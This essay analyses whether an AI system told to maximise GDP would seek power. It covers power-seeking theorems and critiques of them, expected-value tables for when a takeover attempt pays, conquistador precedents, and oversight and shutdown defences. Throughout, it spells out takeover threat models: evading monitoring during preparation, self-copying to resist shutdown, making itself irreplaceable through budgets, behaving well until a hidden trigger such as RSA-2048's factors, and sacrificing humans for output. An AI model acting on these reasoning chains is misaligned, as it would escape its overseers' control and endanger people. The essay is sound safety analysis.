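POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

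The main theorems concern which actions are best for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Under some conditions on the environment, if the options after action A include a relabelled copy of the options after action B, at least as many shuffles favour A as favour B.

Shutdown is the simplest case. Suppose a very patient agent can reach four states and stay in any of them, and one is being switched off. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements. With 999 other states, it avoids shutdown in 999 of every 1,000 arrangements. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive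 leaves thousands of possibilities. Most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

The result depends on how much the agent values future rewards. An agent with γ = 0 gains nothing from options that open up two steps later, so if rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, it is equally likely to prefer either direction.

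These theorems are about keeping options open, which is far from taking over a country. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering anyone else. Tarsney shows why gaining power and disempowering others are separate questions. People compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. If friends ordering pizza would each go along with whatever any of the others suggested, every one of them has complete power over the order.

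The original theorems also assume that the agent follows the best possible policy, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes this assumption. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent's choice. In one example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses outcome A if the number is 1 and outcome B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, although the rule isn't maximising anything. The result doesn't cover a rule that always chooses A, because no setting can redirect it.

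### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad warns against inferring that agents will pursue power from the fact that it would be useful to them, and thinks the theorems do not show that agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A system might resist being switched off without seeking to rule anyone. Resistance to shutdown helps explain how a system that seeks such power might succeed, but we first need a reason to think it would seek it.

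He also attacks the method of counting options. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If a defender accepts this, engineers have an easy fix for the danger. The defender could instead object that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can learn little about ordinary shutdown by counting states either.

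Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more shuffles that favour crime. Yet the longer list does not make him any more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values depend on how it developed, which the shuffles do not take into account.

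In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so at most they show what might happen if nobody used any judgement. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that, under such weak assumptions, we can expect agents to favour only keeping their options open, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow also suggests that disempowering people could close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad further objects to treating a system as wise enough to defeat humanity while modelling its mind with simple reinforcement learning, which most psychologists consider inadequate even for people.

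These objections work against predicting what an AI system will do when we know nothing about its goal, but they are much weaker in the GDP case, where the goal is known. A GDP maximiser would stay out of Dreamland however many sheep it contained, because counting them produces nothing for sale. A known goal also needs no shuffling. Thorstad's doubts about designers and moral understanding concern condition 2, whether anyone would end up with such a system. But the theorems offer little support for the GDP case either, because we can't tell from a result about most shuffles whether GDP is one of the exceptions.

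A result in Tarsney's paper, partly a reply to Thorstad and Gallow, applies directly to GDP. The paper describes an agent's position by the probabilities the agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose a new position allows every mixture of probabilities the old one did, and also lets the agent shift each mixture a little in any direction. Then any agent that maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others will choose the new position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. This holds for every such agent whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on counting how many goals favour the new position.

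But real choices nearly always close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that without further information about the goal, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. A system with a modest growth target resembles the first agent, and a GDP maximiser resembles the second, because very few futures have the highest possible output.

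Options become easy to rank again when one offers a good chance of nearly absolute power. Almost any such agent would be tempted to take it, unless it already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks the general argument may have little predictive value in a world with many strong rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much the agent expects to gain from lawful growth compared with trying to take control.

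### The choice in numbers

Suppose a GDP maximiser values the output it expects from lawful growth at 100. Taking control would be worth 300, since nobody could then limit what it did. A failed attempt would be worth 10, because people would switch the system off and undo much of its work. If p is the chance of success, an attempt pays when

300p + 10(1 − p) > 100,

which means p > 90/290, or about 31 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show which features of the goal matter.

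| Version of the example | Chance of success needed |
| --- | --- |
| As above | 31% |
| Gains from control come 20 years later, discounted at 2% a year | 47% |
| Same delay, discounted at 5% a year | 87% |
| Same delay, discounted at 10% a year | no chance is enough |
| Value rises with the square root of output | 48% |
| Value rises with the logarithm of output | 68% |
| Output above 150 adds no value | 64% |
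| Output above 100 adds no value | certain success only ties |
| People will probably curb growth, so lawful growth is worth 40 | 10% |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a gain of 300 that arrives 20 years late is worth about 45 today, which is less than lawful growth offers without any risk. A system rewarded for this year's figures would have even less reason to sacrifice them for a coup. But this calculation assumes a fixed gain of 300. If control allowed the economy to grow by 40 per cent a year, as the machine economy did once households got nothing, the gain would grow faster than a 10 per cent discount rate reduced it. Discounting reliably protects against a takeover only if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate that control makes possible, or if the system's horizon ends before that growth builds up.

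A system that literally maximises expected GDP is neutral about risk, so it would trade a certain GDP of 100 for a 50 per cent chance of anything over 200. People are seldom risk-neutral when the stakes are large. If training made a system similarly cautious, so that it valued each doubling of output equally, it would need better than two-to-one odds.

Saturation, where extra output stops being worth anything, seems to offer the most protection. A system with a target of only 3 per cent growth gains nothing from taking control if it is certain of meeting that target lawfully, but it rarely is. Suppose its chance of meeting the target is 90 per cent if it acts lawfully and 99 per cent if it holds power. It would then try to seize power if it put its chance of succeeding above about 91 per cent, even if a failed attempt made missing the target certain.

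Kokotajlo makes a similar point in the discussion Ngo published, using the example of a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach Reno quickly, lawfully and safely. While waiting at a traffic light, the car puts a copy of itself on an unsecured server, in case the world is a simulation and the copy can bargain with whoever runs it for a shorter road. Tallinn replies that the car's goal is still unbounded in an important sense, because a truly limited system would judge the odds too low to bother with. Such a system would need limits on its effort as well as its results, and a cap on GDP growth limits only the results.

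The last row of the table may be the most relevant to a government. The less a system expects to gain from lawful growth, the less it risks by trying to take control. If ministers plan to restrict a system severely, and it learns of the plan while it can still resist, the plan makes a lower chance of success enough to justify resisting.

### Why lawful growth may be the better choice

An argument from economics implies that the value of lawful growth would usually be high. Agents with different values and very unequal strength often do better by trading than by fighting, because fighting is risky and destroys things that both sides could use. An AI system that worked far better and faster than people could become enormously rich by selling its work, and overthrowing the government would then be unnecessary and wasteful.

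On this view, people's weakness would make them easier to defeat but also less of a threat, so AI systems would have less reason to defeat them. AI systems would also gain little by confiscating what people own, because each system would benefit from laws that protected its own property against other systems, including newer and more capable ones. Rich countries do not seize the savings of everyone over eighty, though the owners could do little to stop them, partly because younger savers would fear losing their own savings later. People whose work had lost its value could live on capital and pensions, as retired people do now.

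Unlike the wealthy AI systems in this argument, a GDP maximiser cares about total output rather than its own share. This makes it safer in one way, because it has no reason to take a factory that already produces as much as it can. But the fear of being robbed next does not deter it from taking property either, except where insecurity would reduce production. A territory maximiser has much less to gain from trade, because it wants sovereignty over land, which states seldom sell.

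The argument also assumes that power stays divided. If one system became much stronger than everyone else combined, it would no longer need the law to protect it. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* objects that AI systems which each wanted people out of the way might agree to divide the gains, especially if a few companies had built all the leading ones. A system that trades peacefully today could also take over later. If it needs a 31 per cent chance of success before attempting a takeover, it can grow lawfully until it has one, as long as its prospects under the law do not improve just as fast. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect peaceful behaviour while power remains spread out, but much less reason afterwards.

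### When people's land is worth more than their labour

Defenders of trade sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 of each, then without trade Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

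Comparative advantage means both sides do better than they would without trade, but the principle doesn't compare trade with conquest. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, and if it could save five by taking over Sylvania's land, trade would be the worse deal. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people living there and left them their land, but their labour was not necessarily worth more than the land. Horses went to the glue factory after cars arrived because their work no longer always paid for their hay.

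Yudkowsky's main example is sunlight. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up very little by leaving a gap for us. Yudkowsky compares this to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he could easily afford but won't pay unless he wants to. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, agrees in *But why would the AI kill us?* and adds another motive: people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival, and removing those people could be easier than watching them forever.

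*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* models this choice formally. In its standard textbook economy, n consumers each own some of every good and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. One consumer is a superintelligent AI system that, before trading begins, can kill everyone else and take what they own. The paper proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI does this, and that no other equilibrium gives it more utility. The proof is short because no consumer can consume more than the total goods in the economy.

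According to the post, killing people and letting them live are equally good for the system only if it gets everything it wants either way, and even this requires dropping the model's assumption that more of every good is always better. The post admits that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating. The model assumes that killing is free and always works, and it leaves out production, so the system loses no work when people die. One commenter asked for a version in which people can make things using fewer resources than the system would need. If people owned goods worth 10, and each year produced 8 and consumed 5, the system could take the 10 once or collect up to 3 a year for as long as people remained useful. Over twenty years, it could gain up to 60 by letting them live. If machines could later do the same work using only 4 a year, the system would gain more by replacing people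 than by keeping them, and trade would no longer protect them.

Thorstad describes an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which the universe consists of separate regions and an agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of their values. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources are more useful elsewhere. Thorstad comments that a result like this has little to do with instrumental convergence, because it follows from how the agent weighs one thing against another. That seems correct, and it means that the outcome for people depends on whether the agent cares about anything in the region where they live.

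A GDP maximiser would have some reason to supply households, because a loaf sold to a household adds as much to this year's GDP as a machine part of the same price. But making the loaf instead of the part would lower GDP in later years, because the loaf does not produce anything next year.

### How little an agent would have to care

Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thinks the outcome depends mainly on how much an AI system would give up by sparing people. He estimates that a system in control could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which hardly matters when it has the whole universe to expand into. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people happily spend far more on protecting wildlife or honouring gods they doubt exist. So even a slight preference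 for human survival could be enough for the system to spare people.

Soares replied that the post was about a system that doesn't care at all, and that making one care even a little is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. Christiano still put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at around 50 per cent. His main reasons were that AI systems might fight wars in which a few days' delay could be fatal, and that weaker systems might take over and be unable to neutralise people without killing them. He also thought a system might be too impatient to accept any delay.

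How much GDP a system loses by keeping people alive depends heavily on its time horizon. In the machine economy described earlier, households at first consume 80 of the 100 units produced, and the economy does not grow. If the system permanently cuts their consumption to 70, the number of machines starts to grow, and eventually follows the path it would have taken if households had received nothing, but about six years later. That delay is trivial over a million years, but it reduces total GDP over the next twenty years by 87 per cent. A short horizon therefore makes a system less likely to seize power for distant gains, but gives a system that already has power much more reason not to keep people alive.

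An agent can do great harm without having an insatiable goal. Shoppers who buy factory-farmed beef because it is cheaper do not have an insatiable desire for money, and most of them would rather the animals did not suffer. But people have complete power over the cattle, and the shoppers care more about the saving than about the suffering. An AI system with ordinary, limited goals could treat people the same way. This is consistent with Christiano's point, because few shoppers would insist on the cheaper beef if it saved them only a billionth of a cent. How an agent treats those in its power depends on how much it cares about them compared with what it would have to give up to treat them decently.

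Unlike the shoppers, who did not have to fight the cattle, the system might have to seize power, and a weak motive justifies that only when success is almost certain. If control were worth 103 instead of 300, with lawful growth still at 100 and failure at 10, the system would need a 97 per cent chance of success. But if a government had already given it irreversible control of the police and the power stations, it would have nothing left to seize, and a gain of 3 per cent could be reason enough to stop feeding people.

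## How much generalisation taking control would need

The GDP maximiser in the earlier example would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above about 31 per cent. Whether a system could have such a chance depends on capability generalisation, meaning how competently it acts in situations unlike its training. A planner can practise budgets thousands of times, but it cannot practise taking over the country it runs, because a real attempt would either succeed or put everyone on guard. It would have to rely on what it had learned from other tasks.

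### What a takeover would demand

To take control, a system trained in a simulation or on a narrow set of tasks would have to transfer its skills to the real world. A simulated economy contains firms, prices and taxes, but probably no generals who ignore orders or ministers who confer in private. In the discussion Ngo published, Kokotajlo adds that a system trained only on data it can't affect might do badly when its own actions change the world.

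Preparing to take over a country would probably take months, so even small error rates matter. Suppose a plan runs for a year, and each week the system has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a mistake that would ruin it. Its chance of lasting the year is 0.95^52, or about 7 per cent. At 99 per cent a week, that rises to 59 per cent. A system that made mistakes at the original rate could also reach 59 per cent if it fixed four out of five of them in time. Mistakes are routinely fixed in economic management, where a ministry can correct a bad forecast in the next budget. Fixing them is much harder in a secret plan, because a mistake that people notice may give the plan away.

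Opponents also change their behaviour once they suspect a takeover attempt. A planner can learn how firms respond to taxes from many past cases, but it has no comparable record of how a cabinet responds when its own AI system tries to remove it from office. The cabinet might do something no government has done before, such as cutting the power to its own data centres.

The plan also has to work the first time. An unprecedented operation can succeed if people have practised its parts. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies rehearsed on English beaches, and they had learned from a disastrous raid on Dieppe two years earlier. But the Allies could try again after Dieppe, whereas an AI system caught in a small attempt to take power might never get another chance. It could safely practise only the parts that look like ordinary work, such as persuading officials and moving money, but not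 disabling the army's communications.

### Training task by task

Ngo distinguishes systems that developers train separately for each task from systems that generalise from earlier experience and so can do new tasks with little or no specific training. AI systems that play the computer game StarCraft are an example of the first kind, since they needed the equivalent of centuries of play to master it. Shlegeris pointed out that even a system of the second kind might need to read about a new task and practise it. Ngo agreed, but had in mind a few weeks or months of the system's own time.

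Developers couldn't train a system for a takeover by trial and error on real countries. Ngo doubts that the task-by-task approach would even replace chief executives, because nobody can let a system run a million real companies to find out which habits work. A system learning to take over countries would have even less to practise on, since there are far fewer countries than companies.

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, replied that the distinction might not matter. He imagined a collection of narrow systems, some of them good at training other systems and at simulating valuable tasks. Together they could quickly produce a specialised system for most kinds of economic work, even though no single system would generalise. The idea comes from a Future of Humanity Institute report by the researcher Eric Drexler. The report argues that automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion,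 a period of runaway improvement in AI, without relying on general-purpose agents. Gleave cares more about whether AI "can cheaply succeed in new tasks", meaning with little computing power and few real-world trials.

Ngo's answer depends on how the new specialist gets its skill. If it inherits knowledge from a parent system, for example by copying part of the parent's network, Ngo counts this as generalisation after all. If the parent only sets up good simulations and training runs, Ngo doubts that the resulting specialist could run a company. Gleave thinks the two methods differ mainly in computing power, since fresh training needs a lot and copying needs little. Both need almost no human time, so the difference might not matter if computing power were plentiful enough.

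Gleave's point is persuasive for most economic work, where customers care about the result and not how the system learned to produce it, but less so for a takeover. A simulation helps only if someone knows what to simulate, and nobody can be confident about how a particular cabinet would act in an unprecedented crisis. New training runs also use computing power that someone is billed for. Some part of the collection of models would have to work out which specialist models the plan needed and combine their work, which is itself a new task. The models would also need a common aim, and connecting a tax model to a hacking model does not give either of them the aim of taking control.

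Garfinkel gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would gain all the necessary skills at once. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but this may be much less true of AI systems. They could be far better than people at most tasks while still doing some badly. An employer can deal with this by giving those tasks to people. A system working against its employer can't ask for that kind of help, though it might hire people who don't know what their work is for.

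### An economic planner and a general model

A policy trained only on economic management would have some of the skills needed for a takeover. It could forecast how people respond to incentives, bargain with ministries and move large sums of money. But it would know nothing about breaking into computers or how soldiers decide whom to obey. If its only outputs were tax rates and budget lines, it would also be unable to talk to military officers.

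Money would be the planner's best route to power. The planner could raise the budgets of agencies that relied on its advice and cut the budgets of those that questioned it. It might learn to do this in training if the agencies that questioned it got in the way of growth. Ministers might then find it hard to replace. To make itself impossible to replace, the planner would need control over the people who could still shut it down, and most of its training would have little to do with gaining that control.

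A general language model that is merely told to raise GDP would start with much more. Its training data would include histories of coups and textbooks on computer security, and it could already write software and persuasive letters. It would still have to put that knowledge into practice, and many historians who know a great deal about coups could not carry one out.

A system that meets one of conditions 2 and 4 is therefore less likely to meet the other. A policy trained on output alone is more likely to pursue output, since a general model would probably follow the instruction as people meant it. But the general model is more likely to have the knowledge needed to take power. The system that best fits the takeover claim is a general model that developers then train heavily on economic results. It could keep its broad knowledge while acquiring a crude goal.

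### The argument from the conquistadors

Ngo thinks it is very hard to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies with historical examples, giving the main ones in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, whose population had been over 200,000. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage at their first meeting and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, yet by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons than he had.

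Kokotajlo stresses how few advantages these men had. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. They knew little about the places they were invading, and they fought among themselves. During his campaign, Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

Kokotajlo uses these cases against what he calls "the China Argument", which holds that an AI system would need almost godlike abilities to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any individual and still can't do it. He thinks a similar assumption may explain why Carlsmith gave a misaligned system only a 40 per cent chance of taking over the world even after it had escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a process of convincing people to obey. A conqueror doesn't have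 to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without fighting. One commenter compared this with great wealth, saying that the richest people got there by staying ahead in a business that could grow to the size of the world, without being a million times cleverer than average.

In the discussion Ngo published, Kokotajlo attributes the European conquests 50 per cent to technology, 30 per cent to experience and organisation, 10 per cent to luck and 10 per cent to disease.

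### What historians say about the conquests

That list leaves out native allies, though many historians now consider them central to the conquest. The archaeologist David Carballo says in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish invasion could not have succeeded without them. The city-state of Tlaxcala alone, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food and a safe place to retreat to. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2023) says that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

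By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan, alongside at least 80,000 native warriors. He attributes the alliances to Spanish diplomatic skill. But *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight histories, reports Restall's later view that even the phrase "native allies" is misleading, because many local leaders formed the alliances for their own ends. If Restall is right, some of the success that looks like the result of Spanish skill came from other people already wanting to fight the war.

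Disease is harder to assess. Kokotajlo at first accepted his critics' point and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of disease (*Conquerors*, 2016). In Mexico, however, smallpox arrived in the spring of 1520 and changed the politics of the war. McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) finds that it killed Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler whose forces had driven the Spaniards out of the capital, after he had reigned for only 80 days. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one, often through diplomacy. Smallpox also killed leaders on Cortés's side, including the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatzin, but only after he had persuaded his people to stay loyal to the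 Spaniards.

So 10 per cent looks low for Mexico, although percentages may be the wrong way to describe it. The news outlet ICT, reporting on Restall's work, attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. If Cortés needed all three, there is no sensible way to divide the credit among them.

Kokotajlo also says that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but historians describe several. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534, but his expedition ended in disaster in the snow of the Andes, and a rival Spaniard got there first. In Guatemala, Alvarado's former allies, the Kaqchikel, rose up twice against Spanish rule. *Conquistadores, Mercenaries, and Missionaries* (2012) counts the Red Sea as a failed Portuguese conquest, although the Portuguese built a fort near its mouth and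 patrolled the strait until about 1550. *Myths of military revolution* attributes Western expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, above all, to European deference to powerful states elsewhere. The Portuguese took ports and mostly left the large Asian empires alone.

### What the conquests imply for AI

Kokotajlo's explanation of why technology was not enough is the part of his case most relevant to generalisation. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He guesses that the Spaniards' experience made the difference. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa.

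This makes the conquistadors a poor model for a system that has never practised a takeover. In that respect, the system would be more like the warriors with the borrowed equipment. Kokotajlo anticipates this problem and suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI system the same benefits as experience. That may be true, but the conquests can't show it, because by his own account the conquerors were not much more intelligent than their opponents.

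The role of the allies, though, makes the analogy more worrying. A system wouldn't need to defeat a whole country if one faction wanted its help against another. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican powers usually taxed the people they defeated without governing them directly, so Tlaxcala had no reason to expect the kind of rule Spain later imposed. A political party that used an AI system to defeat its rivals could misjudge the bargain in the same way. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers fighting people without them, and the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers. This would take less independent skill from the AI than a machine uprising, because people would do much of the work.

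Some participants in the discussion Ngo published also doubted that early gains could grow into world control. Ngo questioned whether one modern person could take over the Stone Age world using only modern knowledge, since reaching most of it would require building ships from scratch. Kokotajlo thought later periods would be easier, and gave the best-suited person alive today about a 10 per cent chance of conquering the world of the 1800s. Another commenter, Max Daniel, thought the chance would be very small in any age, because other people would coordinate against the conqueror and a world empire would be extremely hard to hold together.

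Kokotajlo answered that unity can help an invader. The conquistadors inserted themselves into existing power structures and quickly gained millions of subjects, whereas the divided Maya city-states took about another century to subdue. Daniel found some of this convincing and gave a well-coordinated group of up to 1,000 modern people a non-negligible chance of success in earlier times. He still suspected that the later stages would be harder in a more connected world.

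One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk calculated that premodern empires tended to peak at about 60 million people. The Mongols reached about 110 million, then split up within a generation. That limit may not apply to an AI system, which could govern distant provinces through copies of itself and communicate with them instantly. The point about existing power structures applies more directly to the GDP case. A government that routed its budget, police and power stations through one AI system would create the kind of central authority that Pizarro captured.

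### Testing the question with a board game

Kokotajlo proposed a test using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each run a European power and advance by making and breaking alliances. One expert would play many games against six amateurs. If skill made no difference, the expert would win one game in seven, or about 14 per cent. A somewhat higher rate would show only that skill helps, but 80 per cent would suggest that taking over the world is easy for a player with a large advantage. The test would have an easy version, in which the amateurs don't know who the expert is, and a hard version, in which they do.

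Ngo thought the result would be "almost no evidence about the world, and lots of evidence about Diplomacy". The stronger player wins nearly every game of chess, while in Diplomacy an expert might win anywhere between 30 and 90 per cent of games against amateurs, depending on who the amateurs are. In the board game nine men's morris, perfect play leads to a draw, so a weak player who has memorised the right moves can't lose. A designer could raise the expert's win rate in Diplomacy by making the rules for moving pieces as complex as those of chess, or lower it by adding chance, but neither change would make real governments easier or harder to overthrow.

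Ngo at first doubted that experiments like this could teach people anything important about the world. He then softened that view, recalling the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, which taught people about cooperation using a very simple game. But he thought the lessons would come from watching how people played. People would learn almost nothing from the winner's name about tactics such as ganging up on the strongest player or sparing a weak one who could still take revenge. Kokotajlo replied that armies learn from war games, and that someone could design a game closer to the real world, with unequal starting positions, many possible actions and little scope for planning far ahead.

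Ngo's objection applies equally to win rates for AI systems. Comparing the two versions of Kokotajlo's test would be more informative than either win rate alone, because the rules would be the same in both. If the expert won 80 per cent of games in secret but only 20 per cent when the amateurs knew, the advantage would depend heavily on concealment. How far this applied to real politics would still be uncertain.

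### Opposition and correction

People who oppose a takeover start with control of nearly everything, including the land, the army and the power stations. A planner in charge of the national budget can move money only while banks and officials carry out its instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore list access and persistence as conditions separate from capability. Even with a brilliant plan, a system can't take control unless it can reach the machinery it needs and stay in operation long enough to use it.

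The time needed for preparation gives people a chance to intervene. Suppose an attempt would succeed 60 per cent of the time if it came as a surprise, and preparing it takes a year. If people have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the plan each month, and discovery is as bad for the system as a failed attempt, its overall chance is

0.6 × 0.95^12 ≈ 32 per cent,

which is just above the 31 per cent in the earlier example. If the monthly chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 17 per cent, and lawful growth is the better choice. But a system that could prepare in three months would still have a 44 per cent chance. Oversight therefore deters a slow plan much better than a fast one. It also deters only a system that judges its chances correctly, and a system in a situation it has never met may not.

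Monitoring catches some harmful plans, but it is imperfect and tends to become harder as systems grow more capable.

Rival AI systems could help people resist one that tried to take control. Gleave thinks there might be many advanced systems with different objectives, especially if progress is gradual, and that the outcome would depend on how well they could collude. One of them might be on people's side while the rest only pretended to be. Ngo mainly asks how large the gap between systems would be, since a defender two years behind the leader might make no difference. A country that used copies of a single model for everything would have no rival systems to help it, and a fault in one copy would probably be in all of them.

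Shutdown is probably the simplest defence against a system that runs on one computer and that people could do without. Sienicki and Sienicki's reasons why a simple off switch may fail include distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection. If a system has copied itself to other computers, people have to find every copy. If hospitals and payments depend on it, switching it off causes immediate harm, so officials may hesitate. And nobody will use the switch until someone realises that something is wrong. Keeping a manual way to run the budget would make a growth planner easier to remove, even if it never did anything suspicious.

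Developers can also try to correct a system before it has real power. Graves suggests giving a simulated robot the chance to steal a simulated reward button, then training it not to. As robots improve, developers could build more complicated temptations. This training might also teach a system how a takeover works, so its safety depends largely on whether the system learns never to betray people or only to avoid betraying them in simulations.

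Graves explains how a system could learn the second lesson. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, and nobody was known to have factored it when he wrote. A system could behave well until it saw the factors, which its developers couldn't show it in a simulation because they didn't have them. They could try to fool the system into believing it had seen the factors, but they would have to know what it was waiting for. Christiano thinks relying on generalisation without further training is a bad situation. He hopes developers would keep training systems on real situations and on simulated chances to turn against people.

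### Where systems stand in late 2026

No benchmark measures the ability to take over a country, but some measure parts of that ability. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

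That is a very fast improvement in work that agents have to complete with little help. The projects are still much easier than a takeover, because each comes with a brief and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. If a plan needed five successes in a row and each had a 41.3 per cent chance, it would work about 1.2 per cent of the time. A system could improve these odds by choosing tasks it was good at and retrying the ones it failed, as long as failure didn't expose it.

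METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 it found that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Going from a working day to a working year would take about eight doublings, or a little under five years at that pace. But most of METR's tasks are in software, where an agent can usually run its work to check whether it is correct. A system trying to convince a general of something would have no similar way to check whether the general believed it.

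The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in February, says that loss of control would require systems that could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. It found early signs of these abilities, but not at the level required. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so its assessment of capability is somewhat dated. The list of required abilities is still useful, because a high score on ordinary work shows only that a system has some of them.

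Taking control of the world would require more than repeating in every country what worked in the first. Other governments would have seen the first takeover and could cut that country's data links, blockade it or attack its power stations. A GDP maximiser that controlled one country might therefore trade with the rest instead of trying to control them.

| Outcome | What the system would have to do beyond its training | What systems had shown by late 2026 |
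| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale disruption | Very little, if it already has authority. It could go on making familiar decisions while conditions changed around it. | Agents complete a substantial share of freelance projects to a professional standard and do day-long software tasks. These abilities are enough to cause serious harm if people give a system enough authority and don't check its decisions. |
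| Control of one country | Plan for months, win over or disable officials and security forces, and prevent shutdown, all on the first real attempt. | Systems have some of the component skills, such as programming and persuasion. None has carried out the whole plan against a government trying to stop it. |
| Control of the world | Do the same against forewarned states and rival AI systems, then keep control of very different societies. | No AI system has done anything comparable. The conquistadors are only a partial precedent, since they had practised, relied heavily on local allies and never ruled the whole world. |

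## What AI agents have done when given a simple target

No government has given an AI system control of its budget and told it to raise GDP. The closest evidence comes from smaller trials, in which an agent tries to raise a single number in a simulated economy, business or war, and from an incident in which AI agents broke into a real company's computers.

An agent can get a simple target, such as GDP, from a reward in training or from a written instruction. If a language model is told to make money and lies to do so, either the instruction or its earlier training could be responsible. The most useful comparisons change one and keep the other the same.

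### Setting taxes in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist* (2020), simulated people earn income by gathering materials, building houses and trading. A planner sets their income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among them. The people and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, so people change how much they work as tax rates change.

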